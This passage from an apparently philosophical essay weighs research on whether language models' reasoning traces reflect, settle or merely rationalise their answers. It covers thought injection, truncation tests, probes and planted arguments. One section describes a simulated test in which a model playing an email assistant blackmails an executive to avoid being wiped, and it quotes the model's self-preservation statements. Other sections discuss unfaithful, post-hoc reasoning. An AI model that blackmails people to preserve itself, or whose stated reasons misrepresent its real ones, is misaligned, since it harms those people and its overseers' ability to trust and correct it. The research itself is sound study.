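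Reports of inner states can also follow the wording of the prompt. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, gave four leading models an impossible task and had them rate their strain from 1 to 7 with every action. One of their tools was described as resetting their "internal processing state" and relieving strain, but it had no effect on the task. After using it, the models rated their strain 1.17 points lower on average, and a neutral tool had a smaller effect. A person guessing how someone would feel after such a reset might give the same ratings. But Szeider leaves open the possibility that the description changed some internal state and the models reported it accurately.

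### Planting a thought

Experimenters can test detection more directly by putting a state into the network and asking the model whether it notices. Lindsey (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To get a pattern for "all caps", he recorded a model's internal states as it read text in capital letters and subtracted its states for a control prompt. He then told the model that he might inject "thoughts" into it, added the pattern to its states, and asked whether it noticed anything.

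In one run, Claude Opus 4.1 reported a thought that Lindsey had injected and connected it with loudness or shouting. It can't have inferred the thought by reading its own words, because it reported it at the start of its reply, before the injected pattern could have shown up in them. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time when Lindsey injected the pattern at the best layer and strength. He asked whether the model noticed anything unexpected, rather than what it was thinking about, because a pattern for "love" might make a model complete the sentence "I am thinking about" with "love" without recognising anything.

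Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Among coherent replies, Qwen reported an injection in up to 54% of trials, depending on the layer, and Llama in up to 32%. Neither reported an injection in the control trials, of which there were 30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama. But Qwen named the right concept in at most 14% of trials, and Llama in at most 13%. When Qwen named a wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 75% of the time, whatever the researchers had injected.

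If the models had partly sensed the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have resembled it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. In another experiment, they made the model say the concept word beforehand, for instance "Bread" where it would have said "Ok". This helped the model name the concept far more than it helped the model notice the injection, which suggests that noticing and naming depend on different processes.

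Reports of noticing an injected thought also need careful interpretation. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report that the researchers had injected a thought into another model as into itself. At one of the better layers, it reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of trials. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so Lederman and Mahowald think some of those reports reflect real detection.

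Singh and colleagues doubt that the models detect interference with their internal states at all. They added trials in which they left the network alone but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had seemed to pass Lindsey's test, often classified these trials as injections too. When the researchers added the option "the prompt was manipulated", Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Models that detected only that something was unusual would produce these results. Singh and colleagues don't conclude that models can't introspect, and they expect that training could teach models to tell injections from manipulated prompts.

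An alarm of this kind would do little to meet the awareness condition. A lawyer who senses only that something is odd about her decision has a reason to pause, but she hasn't identified a motive that she could accept or reject. A motive that is normal for a model also shouldn't set off the alarm. Karvonen and his co-authors suggest that naturally occurring behaviour, unlike quirks that researchers train into a model, doesn't appear as an anomaly inside the network. If a model routinely defers to professors, that deference is part of its ordinary state.

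A model that can detect a state may still be unable to change it, as it would need to do to resist an inclination without writing anything. Aoki et al. had four models repeat a fixed sentence for 50 turns and gave them a score after each one. The score depended on an internal measure, such as how positive the sentence registered inside the network, but the models weren't told this. Some models showed small effects on some datasets, with no consistent pattern. On one set of sentences, the measure rose about as much when the scores were random. A model that can't adjust its states in this way would have to resist the inclination in its written trace.

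### Recognising one's own trace

In one experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude's reply and then asked about it. Claude disowned the word as an accident. When he also planted the concept of bread in Claude's earlier internal states, Claude accepted the word as intended. The model seems to have checked the word against what it had been about to say. This is the best evidence in these studies that a model can use its internal states to tell its own words from someone else's, though it also shows how easily an experimenter can fool the model.

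Reasoning traces are longer, and an edit can be subtler than an out-of-place word like "bread". Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested four open-weight reasoning models on science, humanities and mathematics questions. They altered half of the traces. Some changes were drastic, such as deleting the second half of a trace or replacing the whole trace with another model's for the same problem. The researchers warned the models about possible tampering, because in early trials without a warning the models did no better than chance.

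With the warning, the models' accuracy was only modestly above 50%, and often not significantly so. On the science and general-knowledge questions, they usually didn't notice when half the trace was deleted. When told there was an edit and asked where, they located a paraphrased or missing step in only a few percent of cases. They located an irrelevant inserted step in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases on one set of questions. But in a related test, accuracy fell well below chance when the inserted step was relevant to the problem but didn't follow from what came before.

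Each model then judged edited and unedited traces from another model, and did about as well as with its own. None of the differences was statistically significant. Napa and colleagues conclude that the models notice abnormal reasoning in general and don't have a special grasp of their own. The study used models available by May 2026 that let researchers insert text into a trace. This excluded the leading commercial systems, so a model like Claude Opus 4.1 might have done better.

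A forward pass processes the model's own sentences and inserted ones in the same way. If an experimenter inserted "I don't want to choose a drug out of deference" into a trace, the model would probably treat it as its own position. Whether that should worry us depends on whether holding a position requires remembering having taken it. A woman who finds a resolution in her old diary, in what looks like her handwriting, may not be able to tell whether she wrote it, but she can still ask whether she agrees with it.

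### Deliberating without observing oneself

A defender of Moran could accept all of these results. The experiments test how well a model observes itself, and Moran denies that accurate self-observation gives people authority over their own attitudes. On his view, a model that detected every planted thought would only be a better observer of itself. A patient who accepts her analyst's interpretation has an accurate view of her anger but no authority over it. A doctor choosing between two drugs thinks about her patient, and once she has decided, she can say what she chose and why without inspecting her mind. Perhaps a model can also report its choices and reasons in this way.

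Moran's account is right about a good deal of deliberation, but it helps least with the question that matters most to Frankfurt's theory, which is whether the model knows what it is rejecting. In the rejection trace, the model disowns its deference to the professor and chooses drug A. Moran's account can defend that choice, because "I choose A" is a decision and the model doesn't need to observe itself to make one. But "I am leaning towards C because a professor favours it" is a claim about a tendency that the model didn't choose, and deciding can't make it true. If it is false, the model has disowned a motive it doesn't have.

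Moran discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop and now faces the gaming table. If the gambler treats his resolution as a fact about his psychology and tries to predict whether it will hold, he is avoiding the question of whether to gamble. That seems true, but he also decides badly if he ignores his long record of broken resolutions, which is a reason not to walk past the casino. Similarly, a model that tends to defer to professors has to decide which drug is best, and it will decide better if it knows that a professor's opinion is likely to bias its answer.

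The reply also assumes that an agent's attitudes follow its judgement. Quassim Cassam objects in *Self-Knowledge for Humans* (2014) that people's attitudes often don't. A man may conclude that flying is safe and still be afraid of it, so he can't find out whether he is afraid by asking whether there is anything to fear. A model may likewise conclude that a candidate's name is irrelevant while the name still affects its decision. When a trace plays no part in producing the answer, the model can't know its reason for the answer by deciding on one in the trace.

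Suppose, though, that the trace does settle the answer, and that the professor's opinion only made the model more likely to think of the patient's weak kidneys. The model can then truthfully give the kidneys as its reason for C, meaning what it thinks counts in favor of C. But it is wrong if it means that the kidneys explain why it chose C rather than A. Moran separates these two senses of "why", and he claims a special authority for people only about the first. A user who asks what a model values also needs an answer to the second, because she wants to know what the model will do when there is no professor in the prompt.

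A model without privileged access could still reach that answer the way Ryle's observer would. It can see the professor's opinion in the prompt, it may have learned that models tend to follow experts, and its developers could tell it how often it does so. Karvonen's small model learned to recognise when a user's opinion had swayed it, without any sign of inside knowledge. But it made that judgement only after it had answered, when someone asked. To meet the awareness condition this way, a model would have to make the judgement without being asked, while it could still choose A.

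## Whether the reasoning settles the answer or follows it

The efficacy condition requires a model that realises it is deferring to the professor, while it can still choose drug A, to act on that realisation. The lawyer who was already walking to the court didn't meet this condition. A trace fails it if the model would give the same answer whatever the trace concluded. Researchers test for this by interfering with the trace, or by looking for the answer inside the network before it appears in the text.

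### Cutting the trace short

Two of the standard tests come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Lanham and colleagues gave a 175-billion-parameter assistant model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 reasoning traces per question, averaging four sentences each. In the truncation test, they cut each trace off after each sentence in turn, had the model answer from the remaining text, and recorded how often that answer matched the one it gave after the full trace. If the answer rarely changes, the model had probably settled on it before writing the missing part.

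The chain of thought changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, where the answer often wasn't settled until the last two sentences.

In the corruption test, another model put a mistake into one sentence and the first model continued from there. In one problem, 30% of "Huhulians" own a TV and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% own at least four. When the other model changed 24% to 20%, the first model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose a wrong answer. The two tests ranked the eight sets of questions almost identically.

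A trace can influence an answer without improving it, and efficacy requires only the influence. On a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, the trace raised accuracy by only one point, yet it changed answers more often than on any other set except algebra. Replacing the trace with rows of dots did not raise accuracy, so extra forward passes alone don't explain why traces help. Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models depended less on their traces on most tasks.

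In the corruption test, the model may notice the mistake and repair it later in the trace. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) prevents this by corrupting a step and deleting everything after it.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, removed one sentence at a time from the chains of thought of 16 models on up to six kinds of task. They define a chain of thought's *necessity* as the share of its sentences whose removal changes the answer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote up to a dozen diagnostic steps for a medical question, but removing any one step changed its answer less than 2% of the time across 486 questions. OpenAI's o4-mini had a necessity of 74% to 88% on five of the six tasks.

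They also compared accuracy with and without written steps, and distinguished *decorative* reasoning from what they call scaffolding. They class GPT-5.4's reasoning about whether a film review was positive as decorative, because its necessity was 0.1%. Kimi-K2.5 got 2% of the mathematics problems right without written steps and 96% with them, but removing any single step changed only 1% of its answers. The steps together clearly helped to settle those answers, although no single step was indispensable.

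Low necessity is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning doesn't affect the answer. A doctor with three good reasons for choosing C would still choose C if someone crossed out one of them. Basu and Chakraborty reply that if a model has *k* independent routes to its answer, removing a step can disrupt at most one in *k* of them, so a necessity of 0.1% would imply at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd. But by their inequality, necessity is *at most* 1/*k*, so a necessity of 0.1% implies at most 1,000 routes. Necessity could be zero with only two. Their results are also limited because OpenAI hides its models' raw traces, so a test that uses only its public interface can remove steps from the visible reply but not from the trace.

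Another of their experiments is more relevant to reflection on values. They wrote short reviews with either one cue or conflicting cues, such as "terrible acting but beautiful story". Claude Opus's necessity rose from 3% on the single-cue reviews to 35% on the conflicting ones, and two other models that usually scored low also reached about 30%. Questions about values often involve conflicting considerations, so results from simple questions may understate how much models use their reasoning when considerations conflict.

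### Reading the answer inside the network

A *probe* is a small program that researchers train to predict something, such as the model's final answer, from the network's internal states. If a probe can predict the answer from states early in the trace, the network already contains information about the answer at that point.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They compared results on a cleaned-up version of MMLU, whose questions mostly test recall, with results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. At successive points in each trace, they tried to predict the final answer in three ways. They applied a probe to the model's internal states up to that point. They also cut the trace off and forced the model to answer, as in the truncation test. Finally, they had Gemini 2.5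 Flash, which saw only the text, name the option the model was heading for, or reply "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign.

On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, while the reader caught up only later. On the graduate-level questions, all three started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues summarise this by comparing how fast each method's accuracy rises over the trace. In the table, a number near zero means that the text revealed the answer about as fast as it became readable by the other method:

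| Model | Questions | Probe compared with reader | Forced answer compared with reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Recall | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Graduate-level | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS | Recall | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS | Graduate-level | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast is very clear for R1 and weaker for GPT-OSS. Because the figures compare rates of improvement, a probe that stayed a fixed distance ahead of the reader would also score zero. The gap also depends on how readily the reader answers, since its prompt instructed it to reply "N/A" rather than guess too early.

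Boppana and colleagues call reasoning *performative* when the model is already confident of its answer but goes on writing without revealing this. In one example, R1 is asked what "New World Order" meant. The probe gave option B a probability of more than 90% from the first step, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times while that probability stayed the same. In a question about Python, by contrast, the probe favoured an answer that was right for Python 2. At step 38 the trace turned to how Python 3 differs, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer.

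If an answer is settled early, the model could stop writing early. Boppana and colleagues tested this by taking the probe's prediction as soon as its confidence passed a threshold. On the recall questions, a 95% threshold kept 97% of R1's original accuracy and saved 68% of its tokens. On the graduate-level questions, an 80% threshold kept the same share of accuracy and saved half the tokens. (Their abstract gives the savings as up to 80% and 30%, respectively, at similar accuracy.) So even on hard questions, R1 writes much of its text after the probe can confidently predict its answer. The lost accuracy roughly measures how much the rest of the trace contributes on balance.

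Boppana and colleagues also counted how often a trace changes course by backtracking, reconsidering or announcing a realisation. In 215 of 522 R1 traces on recall questions, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below it. These traces contained 0.020 changes of course per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. Backtracking was three times as common in the others, though rare in both groups. Boppana and colleagues conclude that changes of course usually reflect real uncertainty. They write in their abstract that such moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction, but a ratio of about two to one doesn't support wording that strong.

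The timing is even less clear. On recall questions, R1 reconsidered about twice as often in the ten steps after a jump in the probe's confidence as in stretches without one, which would fit a change that happened before the model wrote about it. This pattern disappeared on the graduate-level questions, and in GPT-OSS the reconsidering seemed to come before the jumps. The results also varied with the window size. A "Wait" in a trace is some evidence that the model was unsure, but it doesn't show that writing the word changed anything.

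### A leaning is not a decision

Being able to read the answer with a probe before the deliberation begins is not enough to show that the deliberation had no effect on the answer. That conclusion also assumes that the probe has found a decision, and that nothing in the trace could have reversed it.

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports on probes placed just before a model mentioned one of the candidate answers, and argues that such a probe may be detecting the word about to appear rather than a settled answer. Forced answers have a similar weakness. In two mid-sized models derived from R1, they became less accurate in the second half of the trace, and Boppana and colleagues suggest that the models may have been naming whatever they were working on at the time.

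A probe can also find information that the model isn't yet using. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), researchers asked models for their answers directly at successive points in a written calculation. Unlike the probe results, these answers changed a good deal and usually became stably correct only near the end. In other tasks, probes don't find the answer early either. In *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that can act or abstain, a probe did no better than a prediction from the text alone until three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, then became almost perfect at the end. By then, though, the probe may have been detecting a conclusion already written in the trace.

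Stronger evidence for early decisions comes from changing the internal state. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether two small reasoning models would call a tool, such as a weather lookup, or reply directly. A probe predicted the choice with high accuracy before the model wrote the first word of its trace. The researchers then extracted an internal pattern for calling a tool, much as Lindsey did for concepts, and added or subtracted it as the model worked. At the strongest settings, this reversed between 11% and 79% of choices, depending on the model and the task. An unrelated pattern of similar size reversed none.

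When interference changed the model's choice, the traces often justified the new one. In one example, a user asks a model to play "Baby Shark", but the only tool available sets the volume. Without interference, the model explains that it can't play music, but with interference it reasons that the right action must be to set the volume to 100.

This shows that an internal push can produce both a choice and a rationalisation of it, but it doesn't show that the trace had no effect. The researchers applied the push throughout the writing, so it could have worked through the text. The smaller model, Qwen3-4B, was also easier to push when it wrote a trace. On one task, the strongest push made it call a tool in 62% of cases when it reasoned first, but in only 29% when it didn't. This difference is hard to explain if the decision was already final and the trace had no influence on it. Even without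 interference, the probe's prediction changed between the start and end of the trace in a little under 20% of cases.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives the clearest reason to distinguish a model settling its answer early from its reasoning having no effect. The paper tested five models without special reasoning training on yes-or-no tasks, including spotting anachronisms. For 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, replacing the reasoning trace with dots changed at most 20% of the answers. But on the anachronism task, replacing the trace with a misleading one changed more than half of each model's answers. The models mostly didn't need a trace to reach their answers, but a misleading trace could still change them.

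Cox and colleagues also doubt that the signal their probes found means anything like "my answer is yes". It seems to represent general ideas, such as "impossible", that point towards an answer when a particular question activates them. They did find cases that look like true post-hoc reasoning. When they pushed a model's internal states towards a wrong answer, it sometimes stated only true premises and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow. But here too the push continued while the model was writing its answer, so the push may have changed the answer directly.

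A person can lean one way before reflecting and still reflect. A doctor may think of drug C as soon as she sees a patient, then read the record and prescribe C. The truncation test would count her reading as post-hoc, because she would have said C if interrupted at the start. But if the record had shown an allergy to C, she would have prescribed something else. The lawyer on her way to court, by contrast, would have filed the will even if she had decided against it. The truncation test shows what an agent would do without finishing its deliberation, but efficacy depends on what it would do if the deliberation came out differently.

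The share of answers that change can be low even when deliberation works well. Suppose a model initially favours the right answer on 90 of 100 questions, and its trace keeps all 90 and corrects 8 of the 10 mistakes. Only 8% of the answers have changed, which looks like the school science results, but the trace has corrected most of the errors.

### Whether checking catches mistakes

This suggests a way to tell confirming from performing. A model that is checking its leanings should abandon wrong ones much more often than right ones, while a model that is performing should abandon both at about the same rate. Lanham's figures look poor by this standard. On the harder of two sets of school science questions, the trace raised accuracy from 88% to 90%, so on balance it removed about two errors in twelve. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes a plainer failure, in which a model's reasoning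 mentions the premise that should decide the question but its answer ignores it.

Studies of self-correction examine the same ability after the model has answered. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek to write trick questions for a psychological test. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Each question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and it couldn't be copied from an existing test. Other models judged the questions.

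Only 23% of the questions were valid at first. The models then explained why each failed question had failed, wrote themselves advice and tried again, which raised the share to 44%. But a plain second attempt, without any advice, did about as well as two of the three kinds of advice. When a second attempt failed, it failed in the same way as the first 85% of the time, compared with about 75% if failures had occurred at random in their usual proportions. One model, o4-mini, submitted a riddle about lily pads after reasoning that it wasn't part of the existing tests, although it was. On its second attempt, it submitted the riddle again with the same justification.

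Weatherhead and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from having another chance. The most useful part of their design is the comparison with a plain retry, which separates the effect of reflecting from the effect of trying again. However, the test used models from 2025 or earlier and a single unusual task, and the judges agreed only moderately with human raters.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*. They sorted 277,534 steps of mathematical reasoning into 17 types and found that when models double-check an answer, they mostly look over their work without revising it. When prompted to reflect more fully, such as by finding the cause of an error, the models fixed 43 of 62 mistakes that they had previously failed to correct. How much the reflection helped depends on how many of the 62 the models would have fixed by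 simply trying again.

These tests all rely on knowing the right answer, and questions about values often don't have an agreed one. In the professor case, a researcher could instead sort the model's leanings by their source. The first group would contain prompts where the model, forced to answer at once, says C if it sees the professor's opinion and A if it doesn't. In the second group it would say C either way, because the record favours C. The researcher would then let the model write a full trace for every prompt. If it gives up C much more often in the first group than in the second, its deliberation is distinguishing leanings based on deference from those based on the record. If it gives up C equally often in both, the trace may still be a kind of reasoning, but the model isn't using it to review its motive.

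To count as reflection, the model's verdict on whether to follow the professor would also have to affect its answer. A researcher could test this by making two copies of the same trace, inserting a verdict for following the professor in one and a verdict against in the other, and letting the model finish each. If the model answers C equally often after both, the verdict does not affect its answer.

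## Whether the conclusion responds to reasons

A verdict written into a trace could decide the answer every time, whatever the patient's record said. A model might reject deference, choose drug A, and keep choosing it even when the record lists an allergy to it. The lawyer who would keep her resolution even if the will were forged has the same fault. The responsiveness condition excludes such cases. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza give the best-known account of it in *Responsibility and Control* (1998).

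### Recognising a reason and acting on it

Fischer and Ravizza ask when people are morally responsible for what they do. They look at the process that actually led to the action, which they call its mechanism, and ask what that process would have done in other circumstances. Suppose the nephew has hidden a device in the lawyer's brain that will force her to file the will if she starts to waver. She files it for her own reasons, so the device never operates. She couldn't have done anything else, yet she seems fully responsible, because her ordinary deliberation produced the action. Fischer and Ravizza would leave the device out and ask how that deliberation would have handled, say, evidence of forgery.

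Fischer and Ravizza divide responsiveness to reasons into *receptivity*, the ability to recognise reasons, and *reactivity*, the ability to act on them. A smoker who knows he has good reason to stop and still lights another cigarette is receptive to that reason but doesn't react to it.

A mechanism is *strongly* responsive if it would recognise and act on a sufficient reason to do something else whenever there was one. Fischer and Ravizza think responsibility can't require this, since that would excuse everyone who acts against their own better judgement. A mechanism is *weakly* responsive if it would recognise and act on such a reason in at least one possible situation, which they think is too little for responsibility. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* illustrates what they call the "problem of strange patterns" with a shoplifter who would have refrained from stealing in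 some circumstances. He is weakly responsive, but few people would hold him responsible on that basis alone.

Fischer and Ravizza settle on *moderate* responsiveness, which sets a higher standard for receptivity than for reactivity. The mechanism must recognise reasons in a pattern that other people can understand. A doctor doesn't meet this standard if she would withhold drug A from a patient with slightly weak kidneys but give it to one whose kidneys had almost failed. For reactivity, it is enough that the mechanism acts on a sufficient reason in one situation, because they think that a process that can act on one reason can act on others.

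*Revising Reasons Reactivity* (2014) discusses the philosopher Alfred Mele's objection that this standard for reactivity is too low. In his example, a man with severe agoraphobia won't leave his house even for his daughter's wedding next door, though he would leave if the house were on fire. His mechanism reacts to one reason, but it seems unfair to blame him for missing the wedding.

Fischer and Ravizza have to imagine what the lawyer would have done with a different will, but an experimenter can rerun a model hundreds of times with one fact changed. The experimenter has to keep the mechanism the same, which at least means using the same model and letting it write a trace each time, since a model that answers without one may work differently.

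### Changing one reason

Suppose the patient's record shows weak kidneys, and the model chooses C because A would build up in her blood. The experimenter changes the record to show healthy kidneys, which makes A the better drug, and runs the model again. If the trace now mentions healthy kidneys and the answer changes to A, the model has recognised the change and acted on it. If the trace mentions them but the answer stays at C, the model resembles the smoker, unless something else in the record still favours C. If the answer changes to A but the trace never mentions kidneys, the model has reacted to a fact that it doesn't cite.

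Passing this test once shows only weak responsiveness. The experimenter could look for an intelligible pattern by lowering the patient's kidney function in steps and checking whether the model chooses A less often at each step. Changing her first name should make no difference.

The trace is an imperfect guide to receptivity, because a network may use a fact without putting it into words. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a tool that separates a network's internal states into concepts. In five small models, they found the concepts active both when the model answered directly and when it reasoned first. Removing these concepts made the answer less likely, so the answer depended on them, but some of the important ones never appeared in the written reasoning.

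The experimenter could instead leave the record alone and edit the trace, replacing "her kidneys are weak" with "her kidneys are healthy". Many studies of faithfulness do this, and Wang and colleagues say these studies count the reasoning as faithful only if the answer changes to match. But according to the record, her kidneys are still weak. A doctor who found the edited sentence in her own notes ought to check it against the record and cross it out. Likewise, a model would be wrong to move to A because of the edited trace alone, though it would be right to do so if the record had changed.

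### Why one edited sentence proves little

Deleting a thought from a trace doesn't stop the model from generating it again. If an experimenter removes "her kidneys are weak", the model may write "given her poor kidney function" two sentences later and still answer C. The unchanged answer wouldn't show that her kidneys didn't matter.

Macar and colleagues designed a method to deal with this and applied it to a simulated case of blackmail. The model plays Alex, an assistant that handles email at a fictional consulting firm. Alex learns from the emails that an executive, Kyle Johnson, plans to wipe it, that only he can stop the wipe, and that he is having an affair. The wipe is due in seven minutes. The researchers collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models.

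Their basic tool is *resampling*. They cut a trace just before a chosen sentence, let the model write the rest again 100 times, and compare how often it ends in each of six kinds of response, from accepting the wipe to explicit blackmail. To check whether a thought returns, they search the new text for the sentence closest in meaning to the deleted one. If it is close enough, they cut the trace there and resample again. A thought's *resilience* is the number of times it comes back before it disappears. They then measure the thought's effect using only continuations in which nothing like it appears.

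The measure of effect is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities. If q_i is the share of runs that end in response *i* when the sentence is present, and p_i is the share when its content is absent, the divergence is the sum of p_i × ln(p_i/q_i) over all the responses. It is zero when the two sets are the same. For a simple example with only two outcomes, suppose the model blackmails Kyle in 40% of runs with the sentence and 38% without it:

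0.38 × ln(0.38/0.40) + 0.62 × ln(0.62/0.60) ≈ −0.0195 + 0.0203 ≈ 0.0008

If removing the thought cut the rate from 40% to 20%, the divergence would be about 0.09, more than a hundred times as large.

Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", usually disappeared after one to four rounds of resampling, fewer rounds than any other kind of sentence took. Their average effect was a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. If there were only two outcomes and the rate of blackmail was near 40%, that would be a shift of two to four percentage points. Sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing Kyle a threat to expose him, had larger effects. Adding self-preservation statements to the traces also barely changed the rate of blackmail.

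Macar and colleagues suggest that such statements are closer to rationalisations than to causes of the decision. That fits the results, but after a statement about the wipe is removed, the emails still announce the wipe, and the prompt still tells the model to consider what its situation means for its ability to pursue its goals. The model could be responding to the threat without writing that it wants to survive. To find out, an experimenter would have to change the emails so that nobody planned to wipe Alex, and see whether the blackmail stopped. Macar and colleagues call their result a null finding and say that it doesn't settle whether models act to preserve themselves.

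The result is a bigger problem for a reader who treats such statements as evidence of what the model values. One of them, "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", reads like an explicit endorsement of a motive, yet the decision to blackmail hardly depends on whether the model writes it.

The researchers also tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical questions. Sentences they wrote or took from other traces changed the rate of blackmail very little. In one case they inserted "Actually, I'm not sure about this" after a remark about Kyle's passcode, and the model went on to discuss his keycard. They got much larger effects by sampling many continuations from the model at that point and keeping one that expressed the doubt they wanted. For some traces, this eliminated the blackmail. The model ignored 24.5% of the handwritten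 insertions and 11.4% of those it had produced.

The model might also ignore an inserted verdict for or against following the professor only because the experimenter's sentence doesn't fit the rest of the trace. The experimenter should therefore use verdicts that the model produces at that point in the trace. Even then, a sampled verdict may be more specific than a handwritten one (for example, "she hasn't seen the kidney results") and may have more influence because it contains a better reason.

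### Planted errors

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, planted whole arguments instead of single sentences. They used 7,186 problems of seven kinds, including mathematics, programming, legal decisions and reviews of scientific papers. For each problem, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible argument with a hidden flaw that led to a particular wrong answer. The researchers placed the argument at the start of a model's trace, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue. They tested twelve open-weight reasoning models and kept only the cases where the planted argument favoured a different answer from the one the model had reached on its own.

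They count the reasoning as faithful if it meets two requirements. The first is *stance consistency*: the reasoning, the explanation and the final answer all support the same conclusion, or the text points to what was wrong when it changes direction. The model has to meet this requirement with and without the planted argument. The second is *causal influence*: the planted argument changes the conclusion of the model's reasoning or its answer.

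By this standard, 49.7% of the cases were unfaithful. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B had the highest score, with 73% of its cases faithful. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (28%) and Mistral's Magistral-Small (26%) were among the lowest. Across models, faithfulness averaged 24% on programming, 28% on mathematics and 70% on legal decisions.

In most failures, the models became inconsistent after the researchers planted an argument. The gpt-oss models and Magistral-Small often began reasoning towards another answer without saying what was wrong with the preceding argument. The Qwen models and those derived from DeepSeek's R1 more often changed direction later, between their reasoning and their final explanation or answer. Han and colleagues call it a *silent correction* when a model reaches the right answer without explaining the change.

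A silent correction can be unfaithful and still respond to reasons. Suppose the planted text is "Her kidneys are healthy, so A is safe", but the record shows that they are weak. The model goes on to compare the drugs and answers C without mentioning the contradiction. Someone reading the trace would find an argument for A followed by a choice of C. But C is the right drug for this patient, and the model may well have chosen it because of the record. If so, its answer responded to her weak kidneys, even though its text doesn't explain how.

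The scores in *RFEval* are therefore a poor measure of responsiveness. A model can score well by following a bad argument to its conclusion, and Han and colleagues call such cases "faithfully wrong". But a model that caught every planted error and said so would score zero under their definition. If it writes "No, her kidneys are weak" and returns to its original answer, the planted argument has changed neither its conclusion nor its answer, so the case fails the test of causal influence.

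Their results on training are hard to interpret for the same reason. In the MiMo family of models, the score fell from 60% after training on example responses to 46% after reinforcement learning was added. In the Olmo family, it fell from 61% to 51%. Han and colleagues suspect that rewarding correct answers makes reasoning less coherent, but some of the drop might instead come from models getting better at resisting bad arguments. And a MiMo model that had only reinforcement learning scored 59%, about the same as the untrained base model.

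von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, report much better recovery. They started from correct traces by nine open-weight models and altered them at one of five points, from a tenth of the way through to nine-tenths. Some of their seven alterations were harmless, such as a correct step by another model. Others were noise, such as random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia, and the rest were misleading, such as a wrong step or a false mathematical claim. The models then continued each altered trace eight times, and in most settings they nearly always reached the right answer.

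The models often corrected these errors openly. In a problem about placing a 5 in front of a two-digit number, the researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying by 9, and a model continued "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and restated the condition correctly. When they inserted a correct step, the same model wrote "Wait, actually, that's correct", checked it with an example and kept it. The model checked both insertions but rejected only the false one. This is better evidence that it responds to reasons than the word "Wait", which models also write when nothing is wrong.

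On logic problems, adding "Wait" after a wrong step raised the models' recovery rate by less than one percentage point. The gain was 7 to 21 points when the researchers had inserted the opening of an unrelated train of thought, depending on where they inserted it.

The difference between the two studies probably comes from how much of the reasoning the researchers changed. Von Recum and colleagues mostly altered a single step and used only problems that every model had already solved. The models did worse when the change came early. Han and colleagues started the trace with a complete argument for a wrong answer, so the model had no correct reasoning of its own to return to. A model may recover from an altered step in a problem it can already solve by solving the problem again, without noticing what was wrong with the step.

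### Responding and copying

Suppose the planted text says that the patient's kidneys are healthy when the record says that they are weak. The model could then behave in at least four ways, and *RFEval* would score them quite differently from someone interested in responsiveness:

| What the model does | Faithful by the standard of *RFEval*? | Does the answer respond to the record? |
|---|---|---|
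| Accepts the claim and answers A | Yes | No, it copies the trace |
| Says that the claim is wrong and answers C | No, because the planted text changed nothing | Probably |
| Reasons from weak kidneys without noting the conflict, and answers C | No | Possibly |
| Reasons from healthy kidneys, but answers C | No | Possibly, though the reasoning doesn't |

Some entries are uncertain because a model that always answers C would give the same answer. To test for this, the experimenter has to make the same change in the patient's record as in the trace. If the model switches to A when the record describes the kidneys as healthy, but stays with C when only the trace does, its answer depends on the record. If it switches in both cases, it uses whatever the text states last or most plainly. If it switches in neither case, it responds to neither the record nor the trace.

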